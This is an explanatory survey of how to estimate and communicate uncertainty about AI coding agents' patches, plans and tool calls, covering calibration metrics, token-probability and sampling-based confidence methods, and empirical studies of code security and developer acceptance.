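# Communicating Uncertainty About AI-Generated Code, Plans and Tool Calls

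## What it means to be uncertain about an action

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on a person's behalf. It combines a large language model, which is a program that produces text, with tools, which are other programs the model can call, such as a test runner or a database. The agent reads files, writes code, proposes plans and runs commands. Some of this work fails, so anyone who receives it has to decide how far to trust it. Researchers who study how to communicate uncertainty ask how to estimate the chance of success, how to present the estimate, and whether it helps people make better decisions.

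Most methods for quantifying a language model's uncertainty began in question answering, where an answer is right or wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on the subject and found almost nothing about agents from before 2024. The older methods carry over to agents only in part.

### A login error

Some customers of an online shop see the message "unknown user" when they try to log in. A developer tells a coding agent to "fix the login error." The agent finds that the shop treats the usernames "Ana" and "ana" as different, so a customer who registered as "ana" can't log in as "Ana". It proposes a patch that converts the username a customer types to lower case before the shop looks up the account.

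"The login page distinguishes capital letters from small ones" is a statement about the code. Its truth doesn't depend on who asks, and a programmer can check it by reading a few lines. "This patch will do what the developer wanted" is a forecast about whether code that has not yet run in the shop, on accounts the agent has not looked at, will satisfy a four-word request. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, using air travel as an example. A language model can explain how to book a flight, while an agent goes to the airline's website, fills in the forms and completes the purchase. Confidence in the explanation requires knowing how booking works, but confidence in the purchase also requires predicting how the website will respond. Lin and colleagues point out that a model's training may never have covered such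 predictions.

Many different actions can be right. The agent could lower-case the stored usernames as well as the typed ones, tell the database to ignore case in comparisons, or keep the distinction and show a clearer message. This complicates a common way of estimating confidence, which is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the replies agree. A program can work out that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but it is much harder to tell whether two actions are equivalent. Lin and colleagues note that two database queries with different wording may return the same result, and two identical calls to an outside service may return different results if something changed in between. Three login patches that look nothing alike might all work, in which case their differences would not indicate a problem.

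The standard depends partly on what the developer wants, which can't be determined from the code. She may want the smallest possible change before the weekend, or she may want the account system cleaned up for good. She may also have meant a different login error, in which password reset links expire too soon.

An action's effects also matter. A thorough repair would rewrite the usernames in the customer database. If "Ana" and "ana" are two people, a careless rewrite merges their accounts and order histories, and without a backup nobody can separate them again. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which wastes a moment, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which can't be undone. Even if a mistake is equally likely with either action, there is a far stronger reason to involve a person before sending the email. Mistakes also carry into later steps. If an agent misidentifies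 early on which table holds the usernames, it will base every later step on that error.

### What counts as success

A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the chance of some outcome, called the success event. "80% confident" has no meaning until someone names that event, and code has several possible success events.

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) used two measures of whether generated code is correct. The first was an exact match with a reference solution, which they considered too strict because code that differs from the reference can still work. The second, which they preferred, was whether the code passes the tests supplied with the task. Programmers use tests widely and can run them automatically. But the researchers also note that a set of tests may miss errors, that a test may itself be wrong, and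 that some tests are "flaky", passing on one run and failing on the next with no change to the code.

Outside the laboratory, people also care whether the developer keeps the code, whether the system ends up in the right state, and whether the person who asked is satisfied. These results differ for the login patch, which has a flaw that the agent did not notice. Customers who registered with a capital letter in their username, such as "Ana", can no longer log in, because the shop now converts what they type to lower case but their stored usernames still have the capital.

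| Success event | What someone has to check | The login patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The test suite reports no failures | Met: every test account has a lower-case name |
| Code is kept | The patch is still in the program after a set time | Met after a week; failed after a month, because the developer removed it on day ten |
| Final system state is correct | Every customer with a valid password can log in, and nothing else has changed | Failed from the first minute |
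| User is satisfied | The developer's own verdict | Met on the day of delivery; failed once complaints arrived |

A patch can also fail its tests but satisfy the user. This would have happened if the agent had rewritten the error message exactly as the developer hoped, but an old test required the previous wording.

Passing tests, being kept by the developer, reaching the correct final state and satisfying the user are four different events, and none is the true measure of success that the others approximate. Tests are easy to run, which is why so much research relies on them, but they cover only the cases their writer thought of. A developer may decide to keep a faulty patch whose fault no customer ever triggers, or drop a sound one because the shop has retired the feature. Checking the final state comes closest to measuring whether the software works, but somebody has to specify the correct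 state beforehand, which is much easier in a simulated shop than in a real one. Satisfaction depends on what the user has noticed so far.

An estimate that is accurate for one event can be badly off for another. Suppose that 70 of 100 patches pass their tests, but only 50 leave the system in the right state. An agent that gives each patch a 70% chance of passing its tests is accurate. A developer who takes that 70% as the chance that the patch will leave the system in the right state is too optimistic by 20 percentage points.

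### Where the doubt comes from

Suppose the agent is 40% confident in its login patch. What the developer should do depends on why its confidence is low.

The request may be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs to know. The shop has two login errors, but the developer mentioned only "the login error." Even a more skilled agent would not know which one she meant, so the agent should ask her.

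The agent may also lack the skill or knowledge for the task. For example, the shop might use a home-made login library that isn't in the model's training data. Lin and colleagues pair missing knowledge with retrieval (looking the matter up) and deferral (passing the decision to someone better placed). Here, the developer could supply the library's documentation, read the patch line by line, or do the job herself. A clarifying question would waste her time because her request was already clear.

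A third possibility is that a tool or the environment is at fault. The test database may be a copy from last spring, or the test runner may time out at random. The developer can't detect either problem by reading the patch more closely. She needs to run the tests again, refresh the copy, or check the result in the live shop. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend verification and repeated querying for unreliable tools. Their own list also includes errors carried over from earlier steps and false agreement among several agents that share the same blind spots.

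Statisticians have an older vocabulary for part of this. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity or noise in the task itself, and epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge. In principle a formula separates them. Imagine many versions of a model, each with different internal settings $\theta$ that fit the training data about equally well, all responding to the same request $x$ with some output $y$. Then

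$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that each version has on its own, averaged over the versions, and the last term is the extent to which the versions disagree. If every version is split evenly between the two login errors, the doubt lies in the request. If each version is sure of its patch and the patches conflict, the doubt lies in the models' knowledge.

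However, a company deploys one model, not a population of them. With a single model there is no disagreement to measure, so the last term is always zero. As Lin and colleagues explain, all the remaining uncertainty then counts as noise in the task, including any that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Researchers use substitutes for the population, such as small ensembles of adapted models. The boundary between noise and lack of knowledge is also less firm than the formula suggests, because an unreliable service adds noise when the agent calls it, but the agent can reduce that noise by calling again.

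A developer who sees only the figure "40%" can't tell whether to answer a question, review the code or rerun the tests. She knows what to do next if the agent also gives its reason, such as "the request could mean either of two errors."

### Measuring a confidence estimate

The base rate, which is the overall share of successes, helps in judging how good a set of confidence estimates is. For example, if success means that all tests pass, and 40 of an agent's 100 patches succeed, the base rate is 40%.

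Estimates are calibrated if they agree with observed frequencies: of the patches rated 70%, about 70% pass. In symbols, $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ in use, where $c$ is the estimate and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. One sorts the patches into groups with similar estimates, takes the gap between the average estimate and the observed success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

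$$\text{ECE}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}_g-\text{average estimate}_g\big|$$

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-Y_i)^2$, and lower is better.

Estimates can also be judged by their discrimination, which is how well they rank successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

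If the agent gives every patch an 80% chance of success, all the patches fall into one group. The average estimate is 0.80 and the success rate is 0.40, so the ECE is 0.40. Because the estimates are too high, overconfidence is also 0.40. The Brier score is 0.40 too, the mean of $0.2^2$ for each of the 40 successes and $0.8^2$ for each of the 60 failures. Every success ties with every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5.

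Giving every patch a confidence of 40% fixes the calibration, lowering the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. But it doesn't help a reviewer choose which patches to read first, because all 100 still have the same number. Spiess and colleagues warn that an estimator that always states the base rate, as this one does, gets a misleadingly low ECE.

Suppose the agent instead rates 50 patches at 60%, of which 30 pass, and the other 50 at 20%, of which 10 pass. The ECE is again 0, but the Brier score drops to 0.20 and the AUROC rises to about 0.71. Unlike the earlier ratings, these help a reviewer choose which patches to check. If she has time for only 50, she can take the ones rated 20%, which include 40 of the 60 failures. A random 50 would include about 30.

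| Ratings given to the 100 patches | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| All at 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 at 60%, 50 at 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| The same groups, at 90% and 70% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 | −0.54 |

The bottom row illustrates recalibration, which means adjusting raw estimates with a function fitted to past outcomes. The agent sorts the patches as well as before but is far too optimistic about both groups. The AUROC is still 0.71 because it depends only on the order of the estimates. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a two-parameter logistic curve that maps raw estimates onto observed success rates. It would turn 90% into 60% and 70% into 20%, and the ECE would fall from 0.40 to 0. It would also turn the uniform 80% estimate into the uniform 40% estimate, which is calibrated but can't distinguish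 good patches from bad ones. Recalibration can correct the level of the estimates, but an upward-sloping curve preserves their order, so it can't add discrimination. It also requires past patches with known outcomes that resemble future patches.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate likely successes from likely failures. Lin and colleagues cite an old result showing that the score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall success rate, plus a term that depends only on that overall rate. The ratings of 60% and 20% score 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20, while the uniform 80% scores 0.16 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.40.

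Raw Brier scores aren't comparable across tasks because of the base-rate term. Always stating the base rate $p$ gives a score of $p(1-p)$. In the example that is 0.24, so 0.20 is an improvement. But Spiess and colleagues mention a set of short programming problems on which GPT-3.5, a model that is now long out of date, passed the tests about 72% of the time. Stating 72% for every problem, without knowing anything else, would score about 0.20 there. The skill score corrects for this by dividing the improvement over the base-rate score by the base-rate score. Even a small skill score can be respectable. According to Spiess and colleagues, the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the data journalists at 538 reported about 0.13 for World Cup football matches.

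Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the estimates are grouped. Suppose the agent gets things backwards, giving 60% to 50 patches of which 10 pass and 20% to 50 patches of which 30 pass. If the two ratings are in separate groups, the ECE is 0.40. If all 100 patches are in one group, the average estimate and the success rate are both 40%, so the ECE is 0. Lin and colleagues report that the choice of groups can change which method scores better.

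### Base rates differ by kind of task

The example gave the base rate, but in practice it depends heavily on what the agent is doing. OpenAI tracks how its own researchers use coding agents and published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded without human intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) for problems, and at an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

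Here, a task counts as a success only if it succeeds without human intervention, which is stricter than counting every success. OpenAI's earlier publication, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), shows how much stricter. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half. In the September publication, an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out can change a base rate considerably. For example, if 60 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 75%, while the true rate could be anything from 60% to 80%. OpenAI had updated its methodology by November, so figures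 from the two publications are not exactly comparable.

The percentages describe only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all tasks of a given kind. For work that would take a person two to four hours, the unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the rise, alongside stronger models. A team that chose its tasks differently would have a different success rate.

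Still, a gap between 79% and 25% is too large to ignore. Suppose a team gives its agents equal numbers of training-run monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, and they succeed at OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25%, for an overall rate of 52%. An agent that always states 52% has an ECE of 0 across all the tasks, but it understates its chance of success by 27 points on monitoring tasks and overstates it by 27 points on serving-code tasks.

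Stating the base rate for each kind of task, 79% or 25%, removes both errors. It also raises the skill score from 0 to 0.29 and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.77, higher than for the best ratings in the example of the 100 patches, even though the agent has not examined its work. Published AUROC figures from mixed collections of tasks should therefore be read with care, since an estimator can score well just by recognising the harder kinds of task. Among the serving-code tasks alone, every estimate is 25% and the AUROC is back at 0.5. A reviewer with twenty serving patches could expect about fifteen failures but could not tell which patches would fail.

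## Estimating whether a piece of generated code is correct

A reviewer looking for the bad patches among twenty needs an estimate of correctness that varies from patch to patch. The estimate can come from the probabilities the model computed while writing the code, from asking the model about the code afterwards, or from comparing several programs written for the same request.

### The probability of the text

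A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the cheapest confidence estimate averages the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the code. For a suggestion made of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_k$, written in a context $C$ (the request and the surrounding code), the usual formula is the geometric mean:

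$$\text{conf}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(t_i\mid C,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(t_i\mid C,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)^{1/k}$$

Without the $k$-th root, this would be the probability of the whole text, which shrinks with every added token and is close to zero for any long program. Some researchers use the ordinary average instead. Spiess and colleagues used it for their main results, though they found that the geometric mean gave slightly but consistently better Brier and skill scores.

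The estimate takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. The company running the model has to release them, though, and not all do. Sharma and David (2025) had to use an older OpenAI model in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* because the newest ones did not provide them.

The main weakness of these probabilities is that they measure how likely the text is, not whether the code works. Suppose the login patch needs a new variable, and "username", "user_name" and "login_name" are about equally common in similar code. Each gets a probability of around a third, so the estimate falls whichever one the model picks, even though the choice doesn't affect the customer. Wrong code can also get a high estimate, because a common mistake is likely text. Spiess and colleagues describe a one-line completion by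 GPT-3.5 that contained a bug despite an average token probability of 91%. Across thousands of line completions, only 52% of those with an average above 90% passed their tests.

The same researchers found that models are well calibrated about single tokens, which is what their training optimises. The probabilities are therefore accurate about which token comes next in the file, but people use them to estimate whether the code will pass its tests.

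### Asking the model about its own code

A second approach is to give the finished code back to the model, along with the request, and ask whether the code is correct, true or false. The estimate is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This takes one more call to the model and still requires access to token probabilities.

Verbalised confidence avoids that requirement. The model writes its confidence as a number or picks a phrase from a scale. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used six levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works with any model but requires an extra call.

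Both versions use the model that wrote the code to check it. If the agent overlooked the capital letters in the stored usernames when it wrote the login patch, it may well overlook them again when it rereads the patch. A written number is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that code rated "90%" works nine times out of ten.

### What recalibration repaired

Spiess and colleagues were the first to broadly measure these estimates for code. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing short functions from a description, completing a missing line in real Python projects, and repairing one-line bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token-probability estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

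The estimates were too high in some cases and too low in others. The ECE of 0.73 came from GPT-3.5's repairs of 120 real bugs. Only 19% of the repairs passed their tests, which implies an average estimate of about 92%. On a set of short programming problems, 72% of the programs passed, but the probability of the whole text was close to zero because the programs were many tokens long, which gave an ECE of 0.71.

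Asking the model to judge its own code did not reliably help. Codex's answers to the true-or-false question, adjusted to count only the probabilities of "True" and "False", had an ECE of 0.07 on line completion and 0.43 on the short programming problems. The ECE of GPT-3.5's verbalised confidence ranged from 0.17 to 0.60. No raw estimate of any kind had a skill score above about 0.05.

Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement was empty. When an estimate has little to do with correctness, the fitted curve moves every value to the base rate, with the same misleadingly low ECE as the uniform 40% rating of the 100 patches. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". Skill scores show where something was left after scaling:

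- Token probabilities reached 0.07 to 0.09 on line completion, with all three models.
- On one set of short functions, the best estimates reached about 0.15.
- On bug repair, nothing rose above 0.05.
- Verbalised confidence stayed at or near zero on every task.

The researchers also measured how many past outcomes Platt scaling needs and how similar the past work must be to the new work. It could take more than 64 examples for the skill score to turn positive. When a curve fitted to one set of short functions was applied to another, the skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. Applying a curve fitted to line completion to short functions lowered the score from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than always stating the average.

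Past outcomes helped more when the prompt included them. The researchers added five earlier completions to the true-or-false question, each labelled with whether it had passed its tests. Choosing the five at random made the raw estimate worse, but choosing them for their similarity to the new completion raised the skill score to 0.08, and to 0.15 after Platt scaling, the best result for line completion. Without examples, the same question had a skill score of zero after scaling.

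### Looking only at the edit

The results for bug repair may have been poor because averaging token probabilities hides the model's uncertainty about what to change. When a model repairs a program, it mostly copies existing code, and those tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a patch has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, where the model had to choose what to change, with a probability of 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.88. If the patch has 100 tokens, 99 of them easy, the geometric mean is 0.98, and the uncertain token barely lowers it.

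Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested the simple remedy of using the lowest token probability in the output (0.30 in both patches). They also tried averaging the few lowest probabilities, and choosing tokens partly by how strongly later tokens depended on them. They compared these methods with whole-text averages on 14 open models and three tasks: fixing 777 bugs, fixing 1,041 security weaknesses, and revising code in response to 900 review comments.

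The lowest token probability did best overall. On bug fixing, after Platt scaling, the whole-text averages fell into only two or three of ten equal confidence bands for most models, and into a single band for several. The lowest token probability still spread over five to nine bands, with an ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.08. This spread matters to a team that wants to accept only patches above some confidence level. With the strongest model for bug fixing, when success meant reproducing the reference fix exactly, whole-text averages produced no estimate above 0.44, while estimates based on the edit went up to 0.73.

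The results were weaker for security fixes, especially when success meant that an automatic checker no longer raised an alarm. In two of the 14 models, the values of even the lowest token probability all fell into one band.

When a model revises code in response to review comments, improbable tokens can again mean only that it had several equally good options, as with variable names. A rule such as "set this cookie's Secure attribute to true" leaves little choice about the fix, so an improbable token is a warning sign, but a reviewer's remark that the team should think about a unified system for some feature has many good answers, so improbable tokens are normal. On this task, the whole-text averages ranked correct revisions above incorrect ones slightly better than the lowest token probability did, but they were too close together to calibrate well.

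A single Platt curve also fitted this task badly, with an ECE above 0.14 in most cases. Lin, Liu and colleagues therefore grouped similar pieces of work and fitted a separate curve to each group. Nine of the 14 models then had an ECE of 0.10 or less when success meant that the revision brought the code closer to the reference version. Those figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the grouping settings that scored best. The researchers estimate that a team would need outcomes for 20% to 40% of the new test set to find good settings.

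### Checking whether several programs behave alike

Sampling estimates correctness by having the model write several programs for one request, with enough randomness that they can differ, and checking whether they do the same thing. Programs that are worded differently but behave the same way count as matching.

The most literal way to find out is to run them. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes the procedure. The paper defines a program's "execution signature" as the list of its results on a fixed set of inputs, where a result is either an output or a type of error. Programs with identical signatures go into one group. If $P(C)$ is the share of the $n$ programs that fall into group $C$, a confidence estimate between 0 and 1 is

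$$\text{conf}=1-\frac{-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)}{\log n}$$

It equals 1 when all the programs behave alike and 0 when no two do.

Suppose the agent writes five login patches. Three convert only the typed username to lower case, and two ignore case in both the typed and stored usernames. A test shop has one customer stored as "Ana" and another as "ben", and a script tries to log in as "Ana", "ana" and "BEN". The first three patches reject both spellings of Ana and accept "BEN". The other two accept all three logins. The two groups make up 0.6 and 0.4 of the patches, so the confidence is 0.58. Variable names don't affect it.

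The example also shows two ways this estimate can fail. If the test shop stores both usernames in lower case, as the developer's own test accounts do, all five patches admit everyone and the confidence is 1, although three of them lock out real customers. Even with good inputs, the larger group is the faulty one. Agreement shows only that the model keeps producing the same behaviour, which may be wrong. Disagreement may also come from an unclear request rather than a faulty patch. If some of the patches had dealt with the expired password links instead, the five would have disagreed even if all of them were correct.

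No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike on every possible input, so each method relies on an approximation. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) compares the outputs of programs from several different models on test inputs, which should help when one model repeats its own mistake. *Code-MUE* (2026) links programs whose behaviour is similar enough, even if not identical, and computes the uncertainty from how fragmented the resulting network is. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* also measures how far apart the groups of programs are, so a difference on one odd input need not count as much as a difference on every input.

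Sharma and David took five programs per problem from GPT-3.5 and compared them in pairs using symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for any input and works out the conditions under which it takes each path. On easy competition problems, the correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was −0.56. It was −0.04 when they used a comparison designed for ordinary language instead, and the model's probability for its top answer had a correlation of only 0.17. Counting all five programs equally worked nearly as well (−0.51) as weighting them by probability, so the method doesn't need token probabilities. With a weaker model, CodeGen, the correlations were only −0.24 and −0.31. The comparison can also make the estimates overconfident, because two programs count as equivalent if the tool finds no difference within ten seconds.

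Sharma and David then used a cut-off to reject uncertain programs. They report 81.2% accuracy in separating good programs from bad, against 36.5% for the model's own probabilities. The cut-off wrongly rejected good programs in 17.5% of cases and, they say, accepted bad ones in only 0.01%. The last figure can't be right as printed, because they had at most 831 problems, and 0.01% of 831 is less than a tenth of one problem. The other figures suggest about 1%, which would still be low.

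Running unknown code requires a safe environment and suitable inputs. Bouchard and colleagues avoided needing either by using a language model to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs. They had first tried a model that researchers use for ordinary text, which is trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, but it put most programs into a single group even when they were different. The language model did much better. When it labeled two programs equivalent, execution confirmed this 93% to 97% of the time.

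They tested five models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Methods based on equivalence had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The table gives the Python results. Its last column uses the share of ten extra programs that matched the original.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, geometric mean | AUROC, lowest token probability | AUROC, share of matching programs |
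|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The geometric mean was barely better than chance for the strongest model, while the share of matching programs remained useful for all five. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact values. The Python problems ranged from easy to hard, so some of the AUROC probably comes from recognising hard problems, as with OpenAI's mixed tasks.

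Each estimate requires generating eleven programs instead of one, plus between 10 and 55 comparisons, depending on how many groups there are. The extra computation may be acceptable for a patch that a developer will read the next day, but it is hard to justify for a completion that has to appear while she is typing.

### Whether confidence tracks security flaws

All these estimates concern whether code works, but working code can still have security flaws that ordinary tests seldom reveal. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examines whether a model's confidence falls when its code is insecure. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks prone to a known kind of security weakness. A program succeeded if it passed all its functional tests and resisted a prepared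 attack.

Between 5% and 17% of the programs succeeded. The models' verbalised confidence was far higher than their success rates, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.25 for Gemini, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini. Token probabilities, available for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, had an ECE of about 0.80. Insecure code is often ordinary, so its tokens are easy to predict.

The paper also reports "False Trust", the share of all programs that were insecure but had a confidence of at least 80%. For GPT-4o-mini it was about 34%. Only about 14% of all the programs were secure, so even if every one of those had a confidence that high, at least 70% of the high-confidence programs were insecure. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the 34% as the failure rate among confident answers.

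Part of the overconfidence comes from a mismatch between question and score. Siddiq and colleagues asked how likely the code was to be secure "assuming the code passes functional tests", but counted programs that failed those tests as insecure. When they kept only the programs that passed, the ECE fell by between 31% and 39%, reaching 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.15 for Gemini. These lower figures are a fairer measure of overconfidence about security. Running the tests before asking about security is also an easy improvement for a team to make, although this step discarded between 46% and 86% of the programs.

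Confidence that the code would pass its functional tests was even less reliable. Qwen's ECE was about 0.77, compared with 0.25 for security in the same comparison. The researchers suggest this is because a dangerous function call is visible in the code, while passing a test can depend on a missing import or a configuration file that the model can't access.

Their "sampling-based consistency" is the share of 20 programs that passed the actual tests and attacks. Its ECE is almost zero, but this isn't strong support for sampling, because a user who already had those test and attack results would not need an estimate.

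Calibration was much worse in real projects. On 125 tasks that required a security fix in an existing code base, the ECE for verbalised confidence was about 0.70 or higher for all three models. Many patches failed before they could be tested against an attack, because the project no longer compiled. These failures explain 45% to 82% of the increase in ECE, depending on the model. Even among patches that compiled, the ECE was about 0.5.

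### Whether developers keep the code

*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of token probabilities, and it measured success by developers' behaviour. It analysed 24,767,961 code completions that appeared in JetBrains editors on 759,983 devices between January and July 2025. All the completions were in Java, Python or Kotlin and came from Mellum, a small completion model with 4 billion parameters. The confidence estimate was the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

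A completion counted as a success if the developer kept it, meaning that at least half of its text, measured by the number of character changes, went into the program. By this measure, developers kept 26% of the completions. They almost always took all of a completion or none of it, so success here is close to the developer accepting the suggestion. It does not show whether the code was still there a month later.

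| Estimate | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| After one Platt curve for everyone | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| After a Platt curve for each person | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| After a curve for each person and project | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The raw estimates were much too high. Fitting a single Platt curve on about 20,000 code samples, each with a passage removed for the model to fill in, cut the ECE by more than two thirds. The skill score was still slightly negative, so always predicting 26% would have worked a little better than using the model's confidence. Fitting separate curves for Java, Python and Kotlin did not consistently improve the results.

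Koohestani and colleagues then fitted a separate curve for each person, using it to predict the next batch of completions and updating it with the results before predicting the following batch. The skill score rose to 0.020, below the 0.05 that the German weather service treats as a minimum. Calibrated estimates would score about 0.02 if they only divided the completions into two equal groups, one in which developers keep 32% of completions and one in which they keep 20%.

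Little of the fall in the Brier score, from 0.195 to 0.166, comes from the model's confidence. Some people accept far more suggestions than others, and a running average of acceptances would alone have had a Brier score of about 0.17. The skill score, which compares each person's curve with that average, was 0.020. More data helped slightly, with skill scores of 0.009 for the least active users and 0.024 for the most active. Separate curves for each project made predictions worse where there was little data, with a skill score of −0.040 in the least active group.

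Token probabilities can have some value for predicting whether code passes tests but almost none for predicting whether developers keep it, because keeping it also depends on what the developer was about to write. Test results depend on the code and its surroundings, and the model has at least part of both in its context. Suppose a developer has decided to fix a login error in the database, and the editor suggests a correct line that converts the typed username to lower case. The model gives the line a high probability and it would pass a test, but she dismisses it because it isn't her plan. Koohestani and colleagues point out that a developer may also accept a faulty suggestion and fix it later. In both cases, token probabilities may be a reasonable guide to whether the code is correct even though they predict the developer's decision poorly.

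Some of the difference may have other causes. The skill scores of 0.07 to 0.09 for line completion came from different models, and from Platt curves fitted to the same kind of data they were tested on. The telemetry study fitted its general curve to artificial gaps in code and applied it to real acceptances, a kind of transfer that had failed for Spiess and colleagues. But personal curves fitted to real acceptances barely did better. Neither study recorded both test results and developers' decisions for the same completions, so the size of the gap between the two remains uncertain.

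## Estimating whether a tool call is right

Suppose a user tells an agent, "I owe Ana 40 euros for dinner, sort it out by Friday." The agent has access to the user's bank account and writes `send_payment(recipient="Ana Ruiz", amount=40, date="2026-12-11")`. This is a tool call. It names a function and gives a value for each of the function's arguments.

The agent may be wrong to call anything, because the user might only have wanted a reminder. It may have picked the wrong function if the bank also offers `request_payment`, which requests money from someone else. An argument may also be wrong, because the user may know two people called Ana and "by Friday" doesn't specify the day. One wrong value makes the whole call wrong, and money sent to the wrong Ana may not be returned.

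An ordinary program can catch some mistakes before the call runs, such as an invented function name, a missing argument or text where a number belongs. It can't detect that the call names Ana Ruiz when the user meant a different Ana. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorted the errors of 18 open models into types. A plausible but wrong value was the most common error for all but two of the models that were right more than 80% of the time.

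### One doubtful token

A function's definition determines most of the tokens in a call to it, such as the argument names, equals signs and quotation marks that follow `send_payment(`. Suppose a call has 20 tokens. Nineteen have a probability of 0.995, and one, the start of "Ruiz", has a probability of 0.5 because there is another Ana. The product of these probabilities is 0.45, but their geometric mean is 0.96, which hides the uncertain token, as it did with long patches. The product is close to zero for a whole program, but it remains informative for a call because a call is short and nearly all its tokens are close to certain.

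### Testing the methods on function calls

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) built the first benchmark for comparing such estimates. They took their requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use in which each request comes with definitions of the available functions. In 1,000 requests, the functions are sufficient. These requests need one or more calls, and some include functions that the model should ignore. In another 240, the only available function is unsuitable, for example one that computes body mass index when the user wants the area of a triangle. A call counts as a success if it matches a reference answer.

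The researchers tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The single-sample methods take the model's most likely call and score it by the product, average or minimum of its token probabilities. The multi-sample methods draw ten more calls and group equivalent ones, as with sampled programs.

Two calls can do the same thing with their arguments in a different order or with different quotation marks. Comparing the exact text misses this, so Ye and colleagues also parsed each call into its function and named values, and treated two calls as equivalent if those matched. A date written in two formats would presumably still count as two different values. The researchers also tried the kind of sentence-implication model that Bouchard and colleagues had rejected for programs. It did badly here too, with an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.75 for exact text, on the one language model they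 tried it with.

| Method | AUROC, sufficient functions | AUROC, unsuitable functions added |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Product, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average over tokens | 0.71 | 0.77 |
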